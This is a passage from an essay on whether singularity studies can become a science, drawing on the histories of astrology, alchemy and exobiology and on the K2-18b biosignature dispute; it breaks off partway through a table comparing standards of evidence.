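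Boudry (2013) distinguishes the problem of telling science from pseudoscience, which he considers the genuine problem, from disputes over where science ends and philosophy or history begins. He calls these disputes territorial and thinks little knowledge depends on them. Much of the argument over singularity studies is territorial in this sense. The accuracy of an estimate of the returns to research, for example, does not depend on whether it comes from a department of economics or of singularity studies.

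### How a field takes shape

Disciplinary territory matters to researchers because it brings posts, students and grants. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to publicly distinguish their work from what they call unscientific. In his best-known example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science as practical and factual when competing with the clergy, and as pure and theoretical when competing with engineers. Eden did boundary work when he separated scientific hypotheses from "pulp" singularities. Nordmann did it from the opposing side when he denied that Kurzweil's graphs had any standing among historians of technology. Either may have had good reasons, but persuading an audience to accept a boundary does not prove that the boundary is correct.

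In 2005 the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a theory of how scientific and intellectual movements arise and succeed. They argued that a movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are dissatisfied with the prevailing ideas in their field. It is more likely to succeed when it can offer jobs, money and prestige, has places to meet and recruit newcomers, and presents its ideas in terms that matter to the people it wants to win over.

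Singularity studies met these conditions only in part. Chalmers had high standing and complained that academics were neglecting the subject. The conference tracks gave supporters somewhere to meet, but no university offered graduate students a career in it, and the word "singularity" put off many of the people the movement needed. The economists of transformative AI did much better on all four counts. They already had posts and prestige, the NBER gave them a place to meet, and they described the subject as a question about growth and wages. Frickel and Gross would explain the success of a mistaken movement in the same way, so this comparison is not evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

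In a 1984 book on the organisation of the sciences, Richard Whitley compared fields by two properties. Task uncertainty is high when researchers cannot be sure that their methods will give reliable results or which problems are worth solving. Mutual dependence is high when they need one another's results and approval to make a recognised contribution. Physics has low task uncertainty, and its mutual dependence is high because physicists need one another's measurements to make progress. Whitley called fields with the opposite combination "fragmented adhocracies", and his examples included management studies, where scholars can build a reputation without using their colleagues' results or methods.

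Research on the singularity fits that description quite well. A philosopher can write about uploading and a futurist about accelerating returns, and neither needs to read the other. Researchers depend on each other more when one uses another's results. An economist who puts a machine-learning researcher's estimate into a growth model will soon object if the estimate is unreliable. Using each other's estimates in this way would probably do more to create a field than adopting a common name.

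### Organised fields that fail as sciences

Astrology shows that a field can be well organised without producing reliable results. It has professional federations, teachers and a research journal, *Correlation*. In 1977, Geoffrey Dean, founding president of the Federation of Australian Astrologers in Western Australia, and Arthur Mather, research coordinator of the Astrological Association in Britain, published a large review of the scientific studies. *An In-depth Philosophical Critique of Contemporary Western Astrology* (Kelly and Saklofske, 2024) counts more than a thousand studies of mainstream astrological claims, many by astrologers who hoped to find support for them. None has produced a reliable effect that independent investigators could repeat.

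Astrologers have not corrected this because they do not use their organisation to correct errors. According to Kelly and Saklofske, they accept positive studies at face value and ignore negative ones, or re-analyse them until they find something favourable. They also have not settled basic differences. In 2023 Chinese astrologers celebrated the year of the rabbit, while Vietnamese astrologers, whose system is otherwise nearly the same, celebrated the year of the cat. The two animals are supposed to give different characters to people born that year, and this claim ought to be easy to check.

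The historian Naomi Oreskes, whom Bárdos and Tuboly cite, found that creation science and homeopathy both have peer-reviewed journals, textbooks, conferences and research facilities. Parapsychology is harder to classify because parapsychologists also ran careful experiments.

A sound hypothesis can also lack organised support. Alfred Wegener proposed in the 1910s that the continents had drifted apart, and many geologists ridiculed the idea until new evidence persuaded them in the 1960s. So although singularity studies has few academic posts and journals, their number is not evidence for or against its hypotheses.

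### Eight standards for singularity studies

The list below is a synthesis for this reference. None of the authors proposed it, though each standard draws on at least one of them. Each standard comes with a sign an outsider could look for.

| Standard | Draws on | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions | Kuhn on shared rules; Whitley on task uncertainty | Rival groups sort the same list of cases in the same way |
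| Stated observations that would count against a claim | Popper on what a theory forbids | Authors publish the refuting result before anyone collects the data |
| Measures with known error | Kuhn on criteria for a solved puzzle; Pigliucci on empirical support | Each figure has an error range, and a second method gives a similar answer |
| Dated forecasts that somebody scores | Popper on risk; Lakatos on novel facts and a public record | A public register shows every forecast, its deadline, its outcome and its score |
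| Replication with access to data | Kelly and Saklofske on independent repetition; Hansson on reliability | An outside team obtains the data and reports whether it found the same result |
| Correction of past errors | Popper on rescued theories; Thagard on unsolved problems | After a miss, authors name the faulty assumption and change the model |
| Independence from interested parties | Gieryn on scientists' interests; Frickel and Gross on resources | Authors declare their funding, and people with no stake in the result check it |
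| Training and peer review | Bunge and Thagard on the community | Courses teach the shared methods, and editors choose referees from outside the authors' circle |

No single standard is necessary for a field to be a science. Palaeontologists cannot rerun an extinction, but their colleagues can re-examine the fossils. Nobody will be able to rerun an intelligence explosion either, but two laboratories can separately measure how much AI assistance shortens the same research task and compare their results.

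Judging a field by the number of standards it meets would be a mistake, because astrology would get credit for its courses and its journal. Training and peer review spread bad methods as efficiently as good ones, so their value depends on the methods. A group that publishes refutable claims, scores its forecasts and corrects its errors deserves more trust than a department that does none of these things, even if the group has no students.

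Two of the standards, access to data and independence, can also conflict. The companies that build the most capable AI systems hold much of the best data on AI-assisted research and have an interest in what it shows. An outside team that needs a company's permission to see the data may lose that access if it publishes an unwelcome result. One sign of independence would therefore be a written agreement, signed before the work starts, that lets the team publish whatever it finds.

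## How astronomy separated from astrology and chemistry from alchemy

Few young fields would meet many of these standards. David Wood expected singularity studies to emerge from its murky predecessors as astronomy had from astrology and chemistry from alchemy. If both sciences began that way, a field could start badly and still turn out well, which would be a reason for patience. But historians' re-examination of both separations over the past fifty years fits Wood's account poorly for astronomy and only partly for chemistry.

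### Ptolemy's two kinds of prediction

Astronomy existed alongside astrology in antiquity and did not begin as a reform of it. Claudius Ptolemy, who lived in Egypt in the second century, wrote the most influential ancient work on each. His *Almagest* explains how to calculate where the sun, moon and planets will appear. His *Tetrabiblos* explains how he believed their positions affect the weather, nations and individual lives. The *Tetrabiblos* describes these as two kinds of prediction and ranks the calculation of movements first "both in order and in effectiveness". It adds that this science is desirable in itself, even without the astrology.

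Astrology depended on astronomy because astrologers needed planetary tables to cast a horoscope, a chart of the heavens at a particular moment such as a birth. Astronomy did not need astrology in return, since an astronomer could calculate an eclipse without any opinion about what eclipses cause. Ptolemy tried to keep astrology within limits. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ptolemy on Astrology*, he compiled data he believed was reliable and dismissed practices such as looking for meaning in the numbers of a person's name.

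Mathematical astronomy could therefore pass a hard test some 1,500 years before astrology lost its academic standing. Anyone with Ptolemy's tables could calculate where Mars should appear on a given night, then observe it and measure the error. The error was sometimes large, but because it was a number, later astronomers could try to reduce it. Kuhn pointed out that astrologers had no comparable way to learn from a failed forecast.

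### Astrology as a university subject

Educated Europeans treated astrology as a serious subject for centuries. According to von Stuckrad's *Astrology* (2016), it stayed in the university curriculum until the seventeenth century. Pfeffer's *Reassessing the Marginalization of Astrology in the Early Modern World* (2023) places it within astronomy, medicine and natural philosophy (the general study of nature) at medieval and Renaissance universities. Scholars often used *astronomia* and *astrologia* interchangeably, although they had long divided the science of the stars into two parts.

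Astrology offered physicians practical guidance. The ancient doctor Galen linked the "critical days" of a fever to the phases of the moon. Another treatise, attributed to him, taught physicians to forecast an illness from the arrangement of the heavens when the patient took to bed. Physicians could use such rules to choose when to let blood, though learned medicine never strictly required them.

Astrologers regarded their art as educated guesswork, so a wrong forecast did not embarrass them much. Pfeffer cites a suggestion that the errors may have protected astrology from the Church, because perfect forecasts would have implied that the stars leave people no free will.

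In 1500 astrology was an established discipline with professors, textbooks and a place in the training of doctors, while chemistry had no stable institutional home anywhere. The institutional standing of the two fields at that time therefore did not predict which would become a science.

### Pico's attack and Kepler's repairs

The Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola wrote the most famous attack on astrology, which appeared in 1496, two years after his death. He combined religious and philosophical objections with a list of failed predictions. He also argued that astrologers who claimed, for example, that Saturn made people melancholy had misread Aristotle, who had limited the influence of the heavens to light, heat and motion.

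Astrology lasted long after Pico, though some twentieth-century historians thought he had destroyed it at once. *From the Halls of the Academy to the Streets and Coffee Shops* (2025), a preprint on astrology's decline, cites the historian H. Darrel Rutkin's finding that every Italian university taught astrology, alone or within another subject, until the end of the seventeenth century. Direct tests did not end it either. In the early fourteenth century, some physicians deliberately had their blood let at an unfavourable hour and noticed no harm. In the late seventeenth century, Caspar Neumann compared the death registers of Breslau with the moon's movements and found no correlation. Astrologers could explain such results as exceptions because their theory was flexible.

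Nicolaus Copernicus's sun-centred model of the planets was compatible with astrology. A horoscope depends on where the planets appear from Earth, and they appear in the same places whether the sun or the Earth moves. According to von Stuckrad, Johannes Kepler made this point. Copernicus's first disciple, Georg Rheticus, used thirty-two horoscopes to teach his astronomy course.

Kepler is the best historical example of someone trying to do for astrology what Wood hopes people will do for the singularity. He thought that most astrological practice was worthless but that the heavens affected events on Earth. In *On the More Certain Foundations of Astrology* (1601), he tried to rebuild the subject on sounder principles, and in a 1610 book he warned theologians, physicians and philosophers against rejecting all of it. About 800 horoscopes survive in his handwriting, including some for himself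 and his family, so he was not casting them only to please clients.

Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and used this to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the sun on 7 November 1631. Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and astronomer who rejected astrology entirely, watched it happen from Paris that day. Kepler's reformed astrology never produced a result that an opponent could confirm in this way. Since he used the same mathematics in both fields, astrology probably did not fail for lack of able people.

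### Why universities dropped astrology

By the eighteenth century, astrology had lost its place in nearly all universities. According to the preprint on its decline, however, professors of astronomy at Salamanca and Bologna still had to prepare astrological almanacs for medical students as late as 1770 and 1799. Historians disagree about why the other universities gave it up.

Until about 1970 most of them credited the new science. This explanation ran into trouble when they looked for the arguments that had done the work, because critics around 1700 mostly repeated objections that were already centuries old. Social historians then proposed other causes:

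- **Politics.** Rulers disliked forecasts of their deaths. In Mexico, censors of the Inquisition struck the word "uprising" from the drafts of an almanac.
- **Religion.** Popes issued stricter bans on forecasting human choices in 1586 and 1631. Jesuit authors then treated astrology quite differently in their printed books and in their manuscripts.
- **Print and class.** Cheap almanacs made astrology popular, and more and more of their authors had never been to university.
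- **Patronage.** Mathematicians found respectable and often lucrative work in fortification and water management, so fewer of them needed to sell horoscopes.

*From the Halls of the Academy to the Streets and Coffee Shops* argues that astronomy separated from astrology in England because of class. During the Civil War of the 1640s, people without degrees took up political forecasting, and educated men came to associate astrology with unrest and the lower orders. The lawyer and astrologer John Heydon complained in 1664 that the revolutionary decades had let shoemakers, bricklayers and butlers teach astrology. The Royal Society, a body of gentlemen interested in experiments, kept away from it. Michael Hunter, a historian of the Society, attributes this to disagreement among the Fellows, who avoided the subject to keep the peace. He thinks outsiders then took their silence to mean that astrology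 lay outside science.

Pfeffer argues that historians have gone too far in discounting ideas as a cause of astrology's decline. Scholars who edited Galen's works found that he had not written the treatise on forecasting from the sickbed. Physicians increasingly looked for causes of disease they could do something about, which excluded the planets. Students at Edinburgh learned natural philosophy from a textbook by Jacques Rohault, a follower of Descartes, that included a chapter against astrology. Astronomers had more interesting problems to work on, such as comets and the true order of the planets. Professors were largely free to choose what they taught, and those who had lost interest in astrology left it out.

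The social explanations account well for why people stopped defending astrology in public, but less well for why professors stopped wanting to teach it, and an English civil war cannot explain what happened in Leiden or Padua. The older explanation, based on science, accounts for why astrology deserved to lose but not why it lost when it did. Pfeffer doubts that anyone can fully disentangle the causes, and her main example supports her. In 1695 Carlos de Sigüenza y Góngora, professor of astrology and mathematics in Mexico City, announced that his almanac forecasts were a waste of time. He said that the more effort he put into them, the more he got wrong, and that the damage to his reputation among European colleagues outweighed the money he earned.

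Whichever causes mattered most, astronomy was already a working science when it separated from astrology. Astrologers had relied on astronomical tables, and the separation hardly changed astronomers' own methods.

### When alchemy and chemistry were one subject

Chemists inherited much of their science from people who hoped to make gold, so chemistry looks like a more promising example for Wood. But for most of the seventeenth century, there was no clear boundary between chemistry and alchemy. In *Alchemy vs. chemistry*, Newman and Principe (1998) examined how writers of the period used the two words and their equivalents in other languages, and found that "alchemy" was not widely reserved for gold-making until the end of the century, "if even then".

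The distinction between alchemy and chemistry came mainly from Nicolas Lemery, who wrote a popular French chemistry textbook. He relied on a mistaken theory from earlier textbooks that the "al" in "alchemy" had a special significance, when it is just the Arabic word for "the". Newman and Principe proposed that historians call the undivided subject "chymistry", a common seventeenth-century spelling, so that they would stop sorting its practitioners into scientists and dreamers. *Quand l'alchimie était une science* (Joly, 2014) also treats alchemy as another name for chemistry until the early eighteenth century.

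Eddy, Mauskopf and Newman (2014), in *An Introduction to Chemical Knowledge in the Early Modern World*, report that scholars now widely accept the term "chymistry". Newman is not a neutral judge of this, but the Oxford English Dictionary also recognizes this use of the word. Earlier historians had been scathing about the study of alchemy. In 1949, Herbert Butterfield described historians of alchemy as touched by the lunacy they wrote about.

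Chymistry covered far more than making gold. Newman (2015), in *The Problem of Alchemy*, divides it into three branches. The first was what people would now call chemical technology, which included making acids, salts and pigments, refining ores and distilling spirits. The second was preparing medicines. The third was chrysopoeia, the attempt to turn cheaper metals into gold, usually with a substance called the philosophers' stone.

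Gold-making was a reasonable goal given what chymists believed about metals. They thought metals were compounds of the same few ingredients in different proportions and degrees of purity. A smith can turn copper into bronze by adding tin. If lead and gold also differed only in composition, someone who knew what each was made of ought to be able to change one into the other.

### Inside the chymists' laboratories

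The chymist and physician Joan Baptista van Helmont, who worked near Brussels in the early seventeenth century, relied heavily on the balance. His best-known experiment, which Ducheyne (2015), in *Helmont's Mechanical Experiments*, describes in detail, was an attempt to show that plants consist of water:

1. He dried 200 pounds of earth in a furnace, put it in a large pot and planted a willow that weighed five pounds.
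2. He covered the pot with a perforated metal plate to keep out dust, and added only rainwater or distilled water.
3. After five years the tree weighed 169 pounds and about three ounces.
4. He dried the earth again and found that it had lost about two ounces.
5. He concluded that the 164 pounds of new wood, bark and roots had come from water alone.

Van Helmont was wrong to conclude that the willow grew from water alone. A willow builds much of its wood from carbon dioxide in the air, which he had not thought to control. He also left out the weight of the fallen leaves and disregarded the missing two ounces of earth. But he recorded his quantities, kept the earth constant and used water he believed was pure, so that he could trace the gain in weight to one cause. A critic could repeat the experiment and look for what he had missed. Around 1700, the naturalist John Woodward challenged his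 assumption that the water was pure.

In another experiment, van Helmont sealed ice in a glass bottle, weighed it and let it melt. The water took up less room than the ice had, but the weight stayed the same. He took this as proof that none of the water had turned into air. The constant weight doesn't prove this, because any air that formed in the sealed bottle would have been weighed too. He also remarked that anyone could do this a thousand times with the same water, which is more important for the comparison with the singularity.

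Van Helmont assumed that matter keeps its weight through every change, an idea that textbooks often credit to Antoine Lavoisier, who worked more than a century later. Ducheyne points out that van Helmont gave most values only roughly and used little mathematics beyond weights and ratios. But his density ratios for seven metals differ from modern values by less than 2 per cent on average.

George Starkey, an American who had graduated from Harvard in 1646, took van Helmont's methods to London. His laboratory notebooks from the 1650s survive, and Newman and Principe analysed them in *Alchemy Tried in the Fire* (2002). According to a review of the book in *American Scientist* (2003), Starkey began with what other writers had claimed, formed a conjecture, tested it and drew a conclusion. He sometimes recorded that God had revealed a process to him, but he tested those processes in the laboratory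 too, and some of them failed.

In his publications, however, Starkey used the name Eirenaeus Philalethes, described his processes in allegories, and left out steps and ingredients so that readers could not easily copy him. This is the best evidence for Wood's word "murkiness". Someone who read only the books would have thought that Starkey had no method, and a rival could not have checked his results. The notebooks show that a careful worker can publish obscurely, and a field whose members do this cannot correct their errors.

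Starkey taught chymistry to Robert Boyle, whom textbooks once presented as the founder of modern chemistry and an enemy of alchemy. Boyle looked for the secret of the philosophers' stone for forty years and said he had witnessed lead turn into gold three times. He also broke substances such as nitre into their components and recombined them. Isaac Newton copied out Boyle's descriptions of this work and borrowed his term for the recombination, "redintegration", when he recombined the colours of the spectrum into white light. Newman concludes that chymistry helped to shape Newton's optics.

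Newton wrote and transcribed about a million words on alchemy over roughly thirty years. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had bought many of the papers at auction, called him "the last of the magicians" and thought the work had no scientific value. Newman thinks Keynes was wrong. Newton's two chymical notebooks fill 452 pages, mostly with experiments, and contain the word "God" once, in a passage he copied from Starkey.

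The chymists believed in the philosophers' stone, but they also made things that were useful whether or not anyone ever made gold. Discover's *Isaac Newton, World's Most Famous Alchemist* lists new alloys, acids, pigments and distilling apparatus among alchemy's achievements.

### How gold-making lost its place

Principe (2015), in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry*, looked for an experimental refutation that led chymists to give up gold-making and found none. Such a refutation would have supported Wood well. The arguments against transmutation had hardly changed since the thirteenth century, and the newer theory that all bodies consist of one universal matter made transmutation seem more likely, since in principle anything could then become anything else.

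Principe traces the separation of chemistry from alchemy to the Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris, where chemistry gained its first stable home. The minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert founded the Académie in 1666 and forbade its members to work on astrological prediction or the philosophers' stone. Both subjects were politically dangerous, so the ban may not have been only an early stand against pseudoscience. Colbert's successor repeated the ban on transmutation in 1686. A third minister repeated it in 1692, explaining that the king did not want people to think that his coins contained manufactured gold (quoted in Principe 2017, *Rêves d'or*).

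Wilhelm Homberg, the leading chemist at the Académie des Sciences from 1691 until his death in 1715, worked on transmutation throughout his career and claimed in print to have turned some mercury into gold. His protector, Louis XIV's nephew Philippe d'Orléans, built him a laboratory in the Palais Royal. There they used a giant lens to focus sunlight on silver, hoping to turn it into gold.

This embarrassed Bernard de Fontenelle, the Académie's secretary and public spokesman. Chemistry already had a poor reputation. Playwrights mocked chemists, the police had arrested several on charges of poisoning, and the work was dirty and smelly compared with astronomy. When Homberg died, Fontenelle wrote in the official obituary that he had been too capable to hope for the philosophers' stone. Homberg had left a finished textbook that included his claims about gold and had asked his student Étienne-François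 Geoffroy to publish it, but it never appeared. Principe suspects that the Académie may have been involved.

In April 1722 Geoffroy read a paper to the Académie on frauds concerning the philosophers' stone. He described crucibles with gold hidden under a false bottom, and hollow stirring rods that released gold into the molten metal. Historians long treated this paper as the end of alchemy. Principe gives several reasons to read it as public relations:

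- Geoffroy reported no research. He took most of the paper from a book of 1617 by Michael Maier, a believer in transmutation who wanted to help other believers to recognise cheats.
- He did not claim that all transmutations were fraudulent, and he owned more than seventy books on the subject.
- He spoke at one of the Académie's two public meetings of the year, and a popular magazine gave his paper seven pages.
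- France's new banking system had collapsed in 1720 for lack of gold to back its notes, and people were saying that Philippe, by then Regent of France, had ordered the Académie's chemists to make some.

Fontenelle published a much harsher commentary alongside Geoffroy's paper. Geoffroy had avoided the word *alchimiste*, but Fontenelle used it throughout as an insult for people he thought had no place among real chemists. By 1739 a French author could describe chemistry as a useful science and alchemy as a discredited superstition of the past.

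Officials were less consistent than Fontenelle. *La Bastille Alchimique* (2018), a conference paper on the period, describes ministers of the early eighteenth century who appear to have ordered searches for reputed gold-makers. Principe had at first called the loss of gold-making sudden and definitive, but he changed his mind after reading the private papers of the Académie's members. He found that from 1720 to 1770 almost all of its chemists went on trying to make gold or defending the possibility, now in secret. Charles Dufay recorded experiments that seemed to turn silver into gold. Guillaume-François Rouelle, whose lectures the young Lavoisier attended, kept a hidden laboratory for trying to make gold and told students that the most learned chemists did not doubt transmutation.

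So alchemy's public expulsion from chemistry was mostly a matter of respectability. Newman's related explanation is that gold-making had become so popular that it went "down-market". Centuries of failure and fraud must also have contributed, since they made Fontenelle's ridicule easy to believe. But failures were no more common in 1722 than in the decade before, and the chemists who knew them best were the least persuaded by the ridicule. The evidence for this comes mainly from Paris. Swedish chemists in official posts still worked on transmutation in the 1750s, and Principe himself warns against explaining the change by a single cause.

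### What Lavoisier changed

Fontenelle had publicly separated chemistry from alchemy half a century before Lavoisier began his main work. The standard account of Lavoisier's Chemical Revolution, as Eddy and colleagues describe it, centres on the overthrow of phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies were thought to release. Lavoisier weighed what went into a reaction and what came out, including the gases. He found that metals gain weight when they burn because they combine with a part of the air that he named oxygen.

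This weakened the old theory of metals. The phlogiston theory held that a metal was a compound of its ash and phlogiston, but in Lavoisier's chemistry the ash was the compound and the metal was the simpler substance. His 1789 textbook treated anything chemists had not yet broken down as an element, including gold, silver and lead. If lead and gold are both elements, changing the recipe cannot turn one into the other.

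His definition left open the possibility that someone would later break down a metal. In the mid-nineteenth century many chemists thought this likely. They knew of more than sixty elements, which seemed too many, and the atomic weights looked like whole multiples of hydrogen's, which suggested that every element was condensed hydrogen. When Cyprien-Théodore Tiffereau told the Académie around 1852 that he had made gold in Mexico from copper, silver, nitric acid and sunlight, it appointed three of the best chemists in France to examine his claim.

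Tiffereau could not repeat his success in France. He suggested that the French sun was too weak and, decades later, that the process needed microbes that lived only in Mexico. Without a replication, the committee never gave a verdict. By the end of the century the Académie considered it settled that metals were elements and had lost interest. In the twentieth century physicists learned to turn one element into another, but they did it by changing the nucleus of the atom, which no chemical reaction can do.

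Historians have also made Lavoisier's revolution look less abrupt. Eddy and colleagues note that alchemists centuries earlier had already treated some substances as indivisible in practice, because they could recover them unchanged from mixtures. Newman and Principe suggest that the method of balancing weights, which Lavoisier used to help build the new chemistry, also came from alchemists, passing from van Helmont to him through Starkey and Homberg.

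### The two separations compared

The two histories differ on most of the points that matter for a new field:

| Point | Astronomy and astrology | Chemistry and alchemy | Singularity studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable observations | Anyone can measure a planet's position on any clear night | A chymist can run the same reaction again tomorrow | Researchers can test each new AI system, but a singularity would happen once |
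| Quantities | Angles and times, since antiquity | Weights, in general use well before Lavoisier | Computing power and time per task, with no agreed measure of superintelligence |
| Time taken | About 200 years from Pico's attack to the loss of academic standing | About 60 years to separate the words (1679 to 1739), and over a century more to settle the question | 48 years from Good's argument to the 2013 volume |
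| What survived | All of mathematical astronomy | Apparatus, substances, weighing and much of the theory | Not yet known |
| Who drew the line | Professors and textbook authors, under pressure from churches and governments | The Académie's administrators, above all Fontenelle | Eden, and researchers who dropped the word "singularity" |

Astronomy, the successful part, existed alongside astrology, the unsuccessful part, from the start and eventually continued without it, so Wood's picture of a science emerging from wishful thinking does not fit this case. If singularity studies followed the same pattern, economics and computer science would keep their models and measurements and discard the idea of the singularity. The people who want to leave the subject to established fields would then have been right.

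Astrologers used the best planetary positions available, but this precision did not make their conclusions more reliable, because the weakness was in their rules for inferring human affairs from those positions. Similarly, a singularity forecaster can know the price of computing to three decimal places and still have no reliable rule for predicting a break in human history from that price.

Chemistry supports Wood better. Alchemists pursued a goal they could never have reached by their methods, but they developed techniques on which their successors built a science. Similarly, even if no intelligence explosion ever occurs, researchers who try to detect one might invent good ways to measure how fast science progresses, which economists would want anyway. This depends on researchers doing work whose results are useful in their own right, as van Helmont's weighing was. An argument about whether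 the singularity will come in 2045 or 2060 would be of no use if it never came.

Fontenelle changed what chemists could say in public long before anyone had good grounds to rule out transmutation, and chemists went on believing in it privately for fifty years. Their case therefore does not support the idea that rigour drove out wishful thinking. Similarly, researchers' current preference for "recursive self-improvement" over "the singularity" proves little, because they may have adopted a more testable claim or may hold the old one under a more respectable name. Ridicule proves just as little against a claim, since Fontenelle turned out to be right that chemists could not make gold but did not know it at the time.

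Neither case supports Wood's expectation of "much greater speed." The quickest change was the separation of the words "alchemy" and "chemistry," which one well-placed institution could bring about in a couple of generations. Settling whether metals could be transmuted took far longer, because chemists had to find out what an element was. A university could found a department of singularity studies within a year, but that would not shorten the work of answering the field's underlying questions.

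Wood also chose two cases in which a science emerged. Astrology had able practitioners, including Kepler, and centuries of data, but it never became a science. Anyone who predicts a young field's future from history has to count such cases too.

Singularity studies differs most from astronomy and chemistry in what researchers can observe repeatedly. Van Helmont could melt the same ice a thousand times, and an astronomer who misjudged Mars could correct the tables and check them again within weeks. Tiffereau's colleagues could dismiss his claim to have made gold because he could not make it a fourth time. A singularity would be a single event, as Grba objected, so researchers can repeat measurements only of the machines that might lead to one.

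## Exobiology, parapsychology and futures studies as closer comparisons

Astronomers and chemists could always observe what they studied, even when their theories about it were wrong. Researchers in three younger fields have lacked that advantage. Exobiologists study life beyond Earth, which nobody has found. Parapsychologists test for abilities such as telepathy, which most scientists think do not exist. People in futures studies work on events that have not happened yet. All three groups acquired journals, societies and university posts, but only the exobiologists won general acceptance as scientists.

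### Simpson's complaint

Exobiology began with a worry about contamination. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg visited the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in Calcutta. *What history tells us X. Fifty years ago* (Morange, 2007) reports that they imagined Soviet leaders might celebrate the fortieth anniversary of the October Revolution by exploding an atomic bomb on the Moon. This would have spoiled the surface before biologists could search it for traces of life. Lederberg then pressed American officials to search for life on other planets, and in 1960 he introduced the word "exobiology".

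The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson ridiculed the project, writing in a 1964 book that this "science" had "yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Exobiology Quotes*). According to Morange, he also argued that studying organisms on other planets would be of no value if they resembled those on Earth, and that people would not even recognise them as alive if they were very different. Simpson had a stake in the matter, since he feared that evolutionary biology would lose money to molecular biology and the space programme.

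Lederberg thought the lack of a second example was the reason to look for one. All known organisms descend from a common ancestor, so biologists cannot tell which features of life are universal and which are accidents of one planet's history. In 2005 the scientists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand offered another reply, quoted in *Introduction: Wallace, Simpson, and the irresistible charm of evolution*. They pointed out that Simpson's standard would seem bizarre to astrophysicists, who spent decades studying black holes before they had good evidence of any. The comparison is slightly generous to exobiology, because physicists had derived black holes from a well-tested theory of gravity, whereas no theory predicts how often life begins.

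### What exobiologists could observe

Exobiologists could do experiments before anyone had found extraterrestrial life. In 1953 the chemist Stanley Miller passed sparks through a mixture of gases meant to resemble the Earth's early atmosphere, and within days produced amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Other chemists could repeat the experiment and vary the gases. Rockets then made a direct search possible. In June 1964, the year of Simpson's book, a board of the National Academy of Sciences began a study of how to look for life on Mars. The resulting report, *Biology and the Exploration of Mars* (1966), said the question had entered "the realm of the testable".

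The test came in 1976, when two Viking spacecraft landed on Mars. In one of their biology experiments, the lander wetted a soil sample with nutrients containing radioactive carbon, which microbes were expected to digest and release as radioactive gas. The sample gave off gas, but hardly any appeared when the lander first heated a sample enough to kill microbes. The designers had expected both results if the soil contained life. However, a second dose of nutrients did not release another burst of gas, as it should have if microbes were growing, and a separate instrument found no organic compounds in the soil. Most scientists concluded that reactive chemicals had broken down the nutrients. Gilbert Levin, who designed the experiment, maintained for the rest of his life that he had found microbes.

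Dick and Strick (2004) recount in *The Living Universe* that exobiology stagnated after the Viking mission, which cost about a billion dollars. But the field had won its scientific standing before the landers reached Mars. By 1965 outside panels were reviewing applications for NASA's exobiology grants. The field gained a journal in 1968 and an international society in 1972. In the summer of 1972 the biologist Norman Horowitz organised Stanley Miller's nomination to the National Academy of Sciences, partly to test whether someone from such a new field could get in. The members elected Miller in early 1973.

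NASA's money explains much of this, but it also did some harm. Academic critics complained that NASA-funded biologists used poor controls. The microbiologist Wolf Vishniac, who lost his place on Viking when costs rose, applied to the National Institutes of Health and heard unofficially that his application had a low priority because he had been "NASAing around".

More important for the field's reputation, exobiology money paid for results that other biologists wanted and that were valid whether or not life exists beyond Earth. Carl Woese, whom NASA supported, discovered that the single-celled archaea form a third domain of life, as distinct from bacteria as bacteria are from plants and animals. Lynn Margulis developed the now accepted theory that parts of complex cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently.

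A definition of the field came late, if at all. In the 1990s, the discovery of planets around other stars and a disputed claim of fossils in a Martian meteorite revived the subject under the name "astrobiology". According to Bunk's *Astrobiology Makes Debut Under NASA*, when the first eleven member organisations of NASA's Astrobiology Institute met in June 1998, they had no director and had not formally adopted a definition of astrobiology. Four years later, about seven hundred scientists attended the field's second conference. The institute closed in 2019, but the research continued. So agreed definitions, which singularity researchers also lack, may matter less at the start than having something to measure.

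A critic in Quillette (2023) objected that astrobiology had journals and degree programmes but no universally established standards of rigour, and that unfounded claims too often reached the popular press. Astrobiologists were already trying to fix this.

### Grading a disputed signal

In July 2021, 125 researchers spent four days discussing how to judge a claim to have found life. Their report, *Community Report From the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (Meadows, Graham and colleagues, 2022), proposes five questions. Two ask whether the signal is real and correctly identified. The others ask whether something lifeless could have caused it, whether life would plausibly produce it in that environment, and whether independent evidence agrees. The questions set no numerical thresholds, so specialists in each kind of measurement have to set their own.

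Astronomers soon had a chance to use them on K2-18b, a planet with nearly nine times the Earth's mass that orbits a small red star. When the planet passes in front of the star, some starlight shines through its atmosphere, and each gas absorbs particular wavelengths. Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues (2025), in *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*, reported that the James Webb Space Telescope had picked up signs of dimethyl sulfide, a closely related gas, or both. On Earth these gases come mainly from living things.

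The evidence was at the three-sigma level, meaning noise alone would produce a signal that strong roughly three times in a thousand. Physicists usually want five sigma, a chance of less than one in a million, before they announce a discovery. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked for more observations and for research into how the gases could form without life.

Other teams could check the claim because the telescope's data were public. Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025), in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*, reproduced the original spectrum with the original settings, then varied how they averaged the data. Astronomers reduce noise by averaging neighbouring rows of pixels on the detector, and the row they start from ought not to matter. The team averaged eight rows at a time and tried all eight possible starting rows. A real gas should show up in every version.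 One version favoured the sulphur gases, four favoured chloroethane, which is made in factories on Earth, and three favoured no particular gas.

Stevenson and colleagues then answered all five questions. The table gives their answers, along with a version of each question adapted to a claim that an intelligence explosion has begun. The adapted versions are new and do not come from any of these astronomers.

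| Question | Answer for K2-18b | Counterpart for an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signal real? | Probably not, since it depends on how astronomers group the pixels | Does the speed-up in research survive a different way of measuring it? |
| Is it correctly identified? | No, because other gases fit at least as well | Could extra chips or staff have produced the same speed-up? |
| Could something else cause it? | Yes, since dimethyl sulfide can form without life | Could a single gain, such as faster programming, explain it without each generation speeding up the next? |
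| Is the proposed cause plausible here? | Only if life there makes far more sulphur gas than life on Earth | Do experiments and chip-making leave room for the claimed pace? |
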